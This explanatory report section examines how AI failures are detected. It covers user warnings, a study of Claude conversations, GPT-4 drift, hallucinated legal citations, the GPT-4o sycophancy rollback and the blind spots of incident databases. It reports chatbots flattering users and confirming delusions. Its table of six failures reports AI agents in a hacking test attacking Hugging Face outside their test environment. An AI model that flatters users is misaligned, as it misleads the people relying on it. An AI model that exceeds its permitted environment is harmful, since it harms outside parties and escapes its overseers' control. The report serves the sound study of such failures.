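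Warning people about these failures may not protect them. In their autocomplete experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither approach reduced the change in attitudes, according to a commentary on the study in The Transmitter. The commentary also expresses doubt that a better understanding of AI would have protected people.

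In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested a milder warning by telling some people that advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a person, although AI had written all of it. People trusted the advice less and rated it lower when they thought it came from AI, but it affected their judgement of the dispute just as much. An "AI-generated" label therefore seems unlikely to protect users from flattery.

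Warnings have worked better in a task where people could check the AI's advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* had people classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a fictitious AI system whose recommendations were noticeably wrong in some cases. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), used three similar experiments to test ways of making people more critical, such as emphasising how often the system made mistakes. It found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from the AI.

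The results may differ because some warnings were easier to act on. Someone warned that a diagnostic system makes mistakes can look at the tissue sample again and disagree. If the warning is that a writing assistant is biased about the death penalty, people can distrust its suggestions, but they have no equivalent to the sample to check. They have also already read the arguments and can't easily work out which of their own thoughts came from them. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differed in subject, participants and wording.

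A warning can also help people notice a bias without making them immune to it, or make them so suspicious that they object to fair answers too. To measure how much warnings raise v, an experimenter would need to give some people a biased assistant and others a balanced one, warn half of each group, and ask everyone which kind they thought they had.

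## Slow and quiet failures found by measuring deployed systems

Experiments can show whether people notice a failure that researchers planted. To learn how often such failures happen in everyday use, someone has to examine conversations that nobody picked for being funny or outrageous. Developers can sample their own logs. Outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions at different times or check its answers against an independent record.

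### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's consumer chatbot, Claude, drawn at random from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, or to let the chatbot make moral judgements or personal decisions for them.

A small Claude model first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe" on each risk. For false beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

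| Risk | Moderate or severe cases analysed | Share of all conversations rated severe | Share with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 7,200 | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements handed over | 7,883 | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Decisions and actions handed over | 13,172 | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could seriously distort someone's beliefs. The risk also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

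Claude misled people more often by agreeing with what they already suspected than by inventing facts, which was seldom the cause. In one group of conversations, users described everyday coincidences as evidence that colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". In another, it wrote romantic messages for people to send, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. Some users who sent these messages regretted it immediately and told Claude the words were not their own.

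Most users who had visibly acted on a false belief expressed no regret and still held it, so they would be unlikely to report a failure. For example, someone who thinks Claude has uncovered a plot against him may well post about the plot, but he won't describe it as an AI failure.

### How far to trust the ratings

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Across the 350 comparisons, Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare broad subjects such as relationships and software, but measuring rare events requires far greater accuracy. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and Opus would produce nearly that many by mistake if it wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe. A check of 50 conversations can't rule this out, because even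 if Opus rated all 50 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

In a separate check, the small model also erred in the other direction, discarding nearly 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. The researchers could count a harm as having happened only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, so they think those figures are probably lower bounds.

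Some of what the scales measure is arguably not a failure. One group that Opus rated as moderate had Claude write entire news articles for them to publish. Those articles may be bad for readers, but it is less clear that the people who requested them lost control over anything they cared about.

Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, who led the work, were at Anthropic, and Claude models rated Claude's own conversations. Anthropic had an interest in low numbers, but only Anthropic had access to the logs, so the study could not have been done without its staff. The results were not flattering, and the researchers published their rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the study. But the conversations remain private, so outsiders cannot rate the same sample again.

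### Better ratings and a rising trend

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with at least a moderate risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, shortly before the sharp rise. But a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump, and the increase continued over several months. The people giving ratings may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 people a month rate conversations about broken code and 50 rate conversations about their marriages. If the code improves and only 500 people rate conversations about it, the share about marriages goes from about 5% to 9%, even though the number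 about marriages hasn't changed. The researchers found that the risk also rose within subjects such as relationships, so a shift between subjects can't be the whole explanation, and they could not fully explain the rise.

Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three risks and even when someone had clearly adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when people had acted on Claude's advice and their messages showed signs such as regret. The laboratory finding that people prefer a flattering adviser therefore seems to hold in real use, though nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

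Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one the model scored highest. This barely changed the share of risky replies. At least on these prompts, the preference model did not push Claude strongly towards taking over, but training with it would not have removed the behaviour either.

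### The same name with different behaviour

In the first half of 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, denied it and suggested that people who use a system heavily start to notice faults they had missed before. Both explanations were plausible, and users who hadn't saved old answers couldn't tell which was right.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare old answers with new ones because they had put the same questions to the March and June versions of ChatGPT. The first version of their paper, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

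Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that this was a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Every number in the prime-number test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it was not, so neither may have been able to tell primes from other numbers. The programs GPT-4 wrote in June failed mainly because it had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers ran the marks along with the code.

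The researchers then revised the paper. With non-prime numbers included, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, and once they removed the formatting marks, more June programs ran than March programs. They concluded that a weaker tendency to follow instructions was a main cause of GPT-4's drift. The critics were right that the original figures did not show a decline in ability. But if a company's software fed GPT-4's code straight into another program, it would have broken however capable the model was.

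Drift has continued with newer models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through its developer interface. They used the same model name both times, but an AI company can update a model without changing its name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Someone who tried a few short prompts on each date might have seen no difference.

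Measurements of drift also have to allow for ordinary variation. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that a single version sometimes contradicted itself when they repeated a question, and reported figures of 2.8% and 7.0% for this. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that none of the outside studies it reviews states how small a change its method could detect, so a study that found no drift may have missed a small change.

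### Four weeks with a chatbot

A chatbot can also change how it treats the same person over several weeks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed four weeks of repeated conversations with GPT-4.1 and estimated, for each week, how likely the model was to respond in various ways to users in different states, such as distress about an event or distress from within. GPT-4.1 asked distressed users steadily fewer follow-up questions. The decline was largest for users whose distress came from within, and the model also became somewhat more likely to set boundaries with them, push back or refer them elsewhere.

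Users' states did not shift detectably over the month, and the decline remained when the researchers held the mix of states at its first-week level. That makes it less likely that people had begun to raise different problems. It is unclear whether the change was bad for users, since a referral may help more than a fifth question. But a user would have had trouble noticing the change, because no single reply was missing anything obvious.

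Researchers have studied the effects of weeks of use by asking trial participants the same questions at the beginning and the end. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it finished the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it.

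Two other randomised trials in 2025, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being, according to Sharma and colleagues. In Kirk's trial, people used chatbots for a month, and the researchers varied how strongly the chatbots encouraged a relationship. People became attached to the chatbots but were no better off.

An individual user could hardly discover any of this. A woman who talks to a chatbot every evening in March may know that she feels lonely in April, but she can't know how she would have felt without it. Trials provide that comparison, although a month is short for detecting slower changes, such as those in the man who lost confidence in writing to his landlord over most of a year.

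### News answers that journalists checked

People usually ask a chatbot about the news because they don't know the answer. In June and July 2025, journalists who knew the answers examined more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated the work. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

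The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The proportion rises to 81% when minor problems are included, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The most common significant problem was poor sourcing, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster, which affected 31% of the answers. The Sofia Globe reports that 20% contained major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

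The 45% could include accurate answers with a missing source, so it is not the share of answers that were wrong. The rate also differed widely between products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

Broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers and object to having the assistants' mistakes attributed to them. The EBU and its members were also pressing regulators to enforce laws on the integrity of information (EBU, 2025), so they may well have marked some answers strictly. But general hostility to AI would not explain why 72% of Gemini's answers had a serious sourcing problem while every other assistant stayed below 25%.

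Most of these faults would be hard to spot in a screenshot, because an answer that names last month's minister reads just as well as one that names the current minister. The EBU and BBC toolkit that accompanies the audit also lists an over-confident tone, unverifiable claims about sources, and answers that change with the wording of the question. A user would have to ask the question again in different words to notice the last of these.

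An earlier BBC study from February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. The comparable figure in the new audit was 37%, so the assistants had probably improved within months. When the audit was published, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the checks on a rolling basis, which would help to distinguish real improvement from the effect of changing the questions.

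### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

Lawyers and people who represent themselves in court have been caught citing invented precedents so often that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of the decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions in the database at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

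Vaquill found that US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More people were using AI systems to write filings, and after a few famous cases judges and opposing lawyers knew what to look for, so the rise does not mean that the systems became worse at law.

An invented citation is unusually easy to catch. Anyone with access to legal research tools can look it up in a minute, and the opposing lawyer has a client who will pay for the search. A judge may then describe the error in a public decision. Both v and s in the earlier formula are therefore high, which makes the database good evidence that the failure is widespread. But the database can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written text and went unchallenged. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026)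 makes the same point about US decisions, which show only the people who got caught and whose judges wrote about it.

The filings also contained errors that are harder to catch. *Mata v. Avianca* became the best-known case in 2023 because two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's entry for the case records ten instances of fabricated case law. It also records seven instances of misrepresented case law, which few people remember.

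Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in such cases by the company LawDistrict. LawDistrict classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. These proportions cover only the errors that courts caught. A clerk can discover an invented citation just by searching for it, but someone has to read a real decision and understand the argument to discover that the decision doesn't support it.

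People sometimes fix an obvious error and leave a less obvious one in place. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that their opponents' brief contained invented quotations. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer responsible admitted the next day that he had used an AI tool, and he filed a correction. It removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The defendants objected again, and the judge later ordered him to pay $2,500. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the court called it a coverup when a party deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that had relied on them.

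Both courts found out because an invented quotation or case had already made people suspicious. If an AI system cites real decisions and quotes them correctly but draws a poor conclusion from them, nothing raises that suspicion. The opposing lawyer will answer the argument as an ordinary weak one, and the judge may reject it without wondering who wrote it. Such a case would never enter the database. The legal research service Lexis is preparing labels for suspected AI errors in citations, case names, quotations and holdings (what a court decided), but none for bad reasoning from a real holding.

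Researchers can measure some of these less visible errors by testing the tools directly. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products that look up real documents before answering, and found that they still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it cited a real source that did not support it, so they had to read the sources, as a careful opposing lawyer would. Outside court, there is often no opponent to check the sources, so a tenant who asks a chatbot whether she can withhold her rent, and gets a real statute with the wrong conclusion, may pay without discovering the error.

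### Five days in April 2025

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew is the best example of the public finding a fault that a developer's tests had missed. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it. ChatGPT soon began to praise bad ideas, encourage people's anger and endorse impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first and shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to users' immediate reactions. Willison (2025), who had called it "relatively thin", welcomed the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good engineering report after a system failure.

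According to the second account, OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

Before release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the version.

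Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within a weekend. One posted its enthusiastic reply to a joke business plan for selling excrement on a stick. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that another pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for encouragement, and got a reply that celebrated hunger. This user was testing ChatGPT, but many others had encountered the flattery in normal use.

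On Sunday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged that the model had become too sycophantic. That night OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

We can't tell exactly how much the screenshots contributed to this. OpenAI was also watching how people used the model and mentions "internal signals, including user feedback". But in its first account OpenAI thanked everyone who spoke up, and user complaints clearly contributed to its decision. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

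### Whether anyone would have noticed a milder version

The April update was easy to catch because its worst replies were absurd and it flattered sceptics too. It also reached all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users within two days, so people could compare its replies with those of the week before.

If OpenAI had made the same change in ten small steps over a year, users would have had no such contrast. Altman blamed the last couple of updates, not only the latest one. If he was right, an earlier and weaker increase in flattery had already passed without an outcry on the same scale.

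Making a fault weaker also reduces its most visible cases by more than it reduces the fault overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amount of flattery in a chatbot's replies follows a bell curve, and that people post only replies at least four standard deviations above the usual average. With 100 million replies a day, the chatbot would normally produce about 3,200 of these. If an update moved the whole curve up by one standard deviation, it would produce about 135,000, and the change would be widely discussed. If the update moved the curve by a quarter as much, it would produce about 8,800. This smaller shift would add a quarter as much flattery to every reply as the larger one, but only about one twenty-third as many extreme replies.

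Some of the 8,800 would certainly reach social media, but so would some of the balanced chatbot's 3,200, and a reader who saw three ridiculous screenshots in a week could not tell which chatbot they came from. OpenAI could detect the difference by giving the old and new versions the same few thousand business plans and comparing the average amount of praise. Its A/B test instead measured whether users liked the new model, and they apparently liked it even at full strength.

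## What incident databases record and leave out

An AI failure may be kept in an incident database after people have forgotten the viral screenshot of it. Researchers, insurers and governments use these databases to judge which AI risks are common and which are growing. Most entries come from the news, so the counts depend on what somebody thought worth reporting, even though they seem more reliable than a collection of popular posts.

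*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best-known databases. When it was written, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

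The AIID relies on people to send in news articles and, less often, legal filings, academic papers or social media posts, which human editors then check. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom had read about an incident and passed the article on. The OECD's monitor starts with clusters of news articles from a commercial service, and language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so an event that returns to the news months later, for example when a court rules on it, may get a second entry.

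### Six stages before an entry

Mengesha and colleagues compare the route into a database to a funnel with six stages: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Suppose the wrong dose in the translated hospital letter makes the father ill. Someone has to detect that he took the wrong dose and attribute the mistake to the chatbot's translation, not to a relative's carelessness. The daughter must still have a record of the conversation, and she must disclose it to a journalist or someone else who will report it. The database then has to capture the report, perhaps because a contributor reads the article. Finally, the case must fall within the database's definition of an incident.

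The formula for public reports covered only the steps up to a user's post, and each later stage lowers the chance that a harm will be entered in a database. A harm with a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages has a 53% chance of being entered. If the chance at each stage is 50%, the overall chance is less than 2%.

Mengesha and colleagues divide harms into three classes by how likely they are to be included:

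| Chance of inclusion | Typical harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sudden, dramatic and clearly due to AI, with a vocal English-speaking victim | A US chatbot says something shocking, the reply goes viral and the company issues a statement |
| Moderate | Detectable and recorded, but hard to attribute to AI or unlikely to be disclosed | People challenge a biased algorithm in court |
| Low | Slow, subtle and spread over many people, often poor or far from the media | A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes |

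In the last example, no applicant can afford to sue and no journalist covers the story. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody describes the pattern. The researchers based these classes on their own judgement and did not measure the chance of inclusion for any of them.

Developers could fill some of the gaps from their own logs, but they have added little to the AIID. In 2023, its editors began marking official responses from developers and the organisations that use their systems. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that about 97% of the 163 reports with this mark did not meet the database's definition of an official response. Most recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or lawmakers, or a comment the company gave to a journalist.

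New laws will probably not change the public record much either. The European Union's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents but does not require authorities to publish them. Laws in California and New York apply only to a few leading developers and to events such as catastrophic harm or a security breach. They don't require public disclosure either.

### Counting conversations about self-harm

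Mengesha and colleagues tried out their method on conversations in which people in the United States sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how many of these conversations included the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. A language model searched the AIID for matching entries and estimated how many conversations each one represented.

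It found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and counted two conversations. For 2025 it found twelve entries and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

Six of the twelve entries concerned individual people, and three described safety tests in which a chatbot gave harmful replies. The other three were about wider patterns: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters; OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts; and a count of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. OpenAI's statement and the count of characters account for nearly the whole range.

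The range is nevertheless much lower than OpenAI's published figures suggest. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By December ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users, roughly 18% of them in the United States, so the estimate implies about 230,000 Americans a week. That weekly figure is already twice the upper end of the range for the whole year.

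OpenAI was also counting people who showed signs of suicidal intent, whether or not ChatGPT answered them well. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower limit, because the true harm can't be smaller than the harm already on record. That reasoning holds only if every case counted was a failure, so it doesn't apply to OpenAI's count.

The researchers made a separate estimate from data on chatbot use. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, then multiplied the result by the share of unsatisfactory replies. Based on OpenAI's tests, they put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

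| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 times as many |
| Conversations estimated from the entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | at least 5,000 times as many |
| Harmful conversations estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of relevant conversations that went badly | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

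According to the usage data, the number of harmful conversations rose much less than the database count did, and chatbots handled each conversation better on average, though far more people were having them. The count rose so sharply largely because OpenAI searched its own logs and published a figure. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini. If it did, the count could jump again without any change in how Gemini responds to users.

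The usage estimate is rough too. OpenAI had measured the share of unsatisfactory replies in conversations it considered challenging, so applying that share to all conversations about suicide probably makes the totals too high. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots and users resembled OpenAI's. Their statistical model put about 59% weight on the conclusion that use grew while the risk per conversation fell, and about 32% on the possibility that the data are inconclusive.

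Even if the true number of harmful conversations in 2024 was a tenth of the estimate, the AIID's two entries would represent about one in 120,000 of them. Most of those conversations did not end in a death, the outcome that newspapers report.

The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many were duplicates or general articles about the danger. Removing these left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, fewer than in the much smaller AIID.

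### Whether anyone has measured the bias

Most researchers who use incident databases warn that the entries are a biased sample, but few try to measure the bias. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues studied 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. Li and colleagues point out that the databases are therefore unlikely to include harms that build up over months or years.

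Li and colleagues found that most incidents hurt people who were not using the AI system, but this finding may partly reflect which harms the databases record. Malicious use played a part in 198 of the 499 incidents, often through faked images, video or voices of real people. Such fakes have an obvious victim and make good news stories. Li and colleagues suggest that slower harms, such as dependence on a chatbot or a loss of critical thinking, may fall mainly on users. If the databases included those harms, users might make up a much larger share of the victims, but the study can't show how much larger.

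Richards and colleagues, who analysed 962 AIID incidents, explain that journalists tend to choose surprising or controversial stories, and that nearly all the articles in the database are in English. Individual contributors' interests also affect what the database records. Seven entries concern ShotSpotter, a system police use to locate gunfire, and a small team of the database's editors submitted many of the reports in this area. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest. One prolific contributor told the researchers about ending searches when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out.

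Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD's monitor. About a third involved sexualised images or other sexual exploitation. Only 79 were mainly about addiction or compulsive use, and the researchers put none in their category for children becoming desensitised. They warn that this ranking reflects what comes to light and is not evidence that slow harms are less common. They did not record whether each case surfaced through journalism, a lawsuit or a regulator, so readers can't tell from the data which harms each route exposes.

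These three studies list the bias as a limitation but don't measure it. Mengesha and colleagues come closest to measuring it, by comparing a database count with an estimate from another source, though only for one kind of harm and with many assumptions.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that insures AI systems, compares the growth of incidents with the growth of use. From 2023 to 2025, the number of incidents in the AIID involving generative or leading AI systems roughly doubled, while businesses' spending on access to leading models grew 25-fold. AI may have become much safer per dollar spent, or newspapers may have lost interest in mistakes that had become routine. Trout and colleagues think extra publicity and growing underreporting both distort the database, and suspect that underreporting has by far the stronger effect.

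A comparison within OpenAI gave a very different result. Between 2024 and 2025, a combined measure of the company's moderation work and the complaints it received grew 5.1-fold, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Problems that OpenAI looked for or heard about directly therefore nearly kept pace with use. This is only weak evidence that a falling share of failures reaches the news, because a company that invests more in detection will find more problems, and many of these cases involve misconduct by users rather than bad answers from the model.

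Epidemiologists sometimes use the overlap between two lists of cases to estimate how many cases both lists missed. Suppose one list has 100 cases, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list includes 40% of the cases on the first, so if the lists are independent, it probably includes about 40% of all cases, which puts the total at 200. But the AIID and the OECD's monitor both draw mainly on the news, so a case on one is more likely to be on the other. The method would then underestimate the total, and it could not detect a kind of harm that newspapers never cover.

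### Lawsuits and complaints

A lawsuit can get a gradual harm into a database by turning it into an event with a date, a named victim and a public document. Jiao and colleagues discuss the case of a 14-year-old who talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months, grew attached to it and died by suicide in 2024. They note that no single reply in such a relationship has to break a safety rule. His mother sued the company about eight months after his death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle this and similar cases, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

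Families also have evidence that people who test chatbots from the outside lack. Someone who tests a chatbot for an afternoon can't reproduce months of conversation with a lonely teenager, but a parent may find the whole history on the teenager's phone. A court can order a company to hand over records that outsiders would otherwise never see.

Lawsuits also leave out a great deal. In George Washington University's litigation database, which mainly covers the United States, Trout and colleagues counted 173 cases involving generative or leading AI systems filed from 2023 to 2025. Filings roughly tripled over that time. But some were copyright disputes unrelated to how a system behaved towards its users, and an allegation is not proof of harm. Suing also requires a loss large enough to justify the cost and a law that the company may have broken, and a customer who paid a few pounds too much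 for a vacuum cleaner has neither.

People whom police wrongly arrest because of facial recognition know they were not at the scene, so they are in a better position to complain than job applicants whom a biased system rejects. The applicants cannot be sure they were wronged, because the employer might have had a good reason. Richards and colleagues mention that Detroit police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and one successful lawsuit.

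Regulators can sometimes uncover failures that users and their lawyers cannot see. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon for keeping children's Alexa voice recordings after parents had asked the company to delete them. The parents could not check what remained on Amazon's servers.

### Who found six failures

The following failures came to light in different ways:

| Failure | Who found it | How | How long it took |
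|---|---|---|---|
| Racist messages from Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Users | They talked to it and read its public posts | Less than 24 hours after release |
| Flattery by GPT-4o, 2025 | Users | They posted its replies | A few days after release |
| Unsuitable advice to teenagers from Snapchat's My AI, 2023 | A *Washington Post* journalist | He posed as a teenager | About two weeks after launch |
| An attack by AI agents outside their test environment, 2026 | The company they attacked, then OpenAI | The company disclosed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Five days after the attack began, then four more to find the source |
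| A teenager's attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, 2023–24 | His mother | She filed a lawsuit | About eight months after his death |
| Inaccurate sepsis warnings in US hospitals, 2021 | University researchers | They compared the warnings with patients' records | At least two and a half years after the first cases they studied |

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills in July 2026. According to the company's technical report, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The first two stages of the funnel are unusually easy to tell apart in this case. Hugging Face could tell that it was under attack, but OpenAI took several more days to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had instead done poor work on a system they were allowed to use, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

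The sepsis system took the longest to expose, although doctors saw its warnings every day. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to diagnose, so a doctor who saw the system miss one patient had little reason to think it was worse than its developer claimed. The researchers needed thousands of patients' records to show that it was. When a journalist or regulator asked about the problem, the developer's spokesperson replied that hospitals could adjust the system themselves.

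In these six examples, failures that were obvious from a few replies surfaced within days or weeks, while those that could be detected only with months of history or a comparison of many cases took much longer. The examples were chosen to illustrate different routes, so they can't establish how long each type of failure usually takes to find, and the delays don't all start from the same point. Any average based on known failures will also be too short, because it leaves out those that nobody has found yet.
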